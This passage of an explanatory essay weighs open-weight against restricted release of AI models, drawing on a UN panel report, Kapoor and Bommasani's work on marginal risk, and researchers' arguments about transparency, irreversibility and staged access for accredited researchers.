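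The UN panel distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release some of what went into them, such as the training data. Outsiders who have only the weights can't learn what the developer trained the model on, which tests it ran but didn't disclose, whether it has a stronger model in-house, or what accidents and misuse have occurred. Open release also makes misuse harder to track, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

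Developers also can't take model weights back once they release them. If someone finds a dangerous ability a month later, people will already have copies, which they can retrain to remove the safeguards. The UN panel rates the developer's power to limit misuse as "almost none" for open models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones.

People who favor restricted access can point out that a developer that still holds the weights can block a dangerous prompt for every user at once, ban a criminal and give defenders a head start. The UN panel's report cites an account by Mozilla staff of using an early version of Mythos to strengthen the Firefox browser. Holding a model back this year also leaves the developer free to release it next year.

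But waiting means that laws and safeguards take shape without independent evidence. Asawa and Gonzalez accept that fear of misuse is legitimate, but they don't think it justifies permanent secrecy or taking developers' policy advice at face value. They also don't think open weights are enough on their own. Few organizations can afford to train a leading model and give it away, and they doubt that regulators would allow the release of a dangerous one. Konwinski doesn't ask for "openness at all costs" either.

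Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the danger a release adds depends on what people can already get. A model that is no better at virology than ones already online adds little risk. The first open-weight model that could really help a novice make a pathogen would add a great deal, and it is also the model outsiders would learn most from studying. Giving accredited researchers secure access to that model would provide much of the knowledge without irreversibly releasing its weights. The developer could publish the weights later, once similar models were available or defences had caught up.
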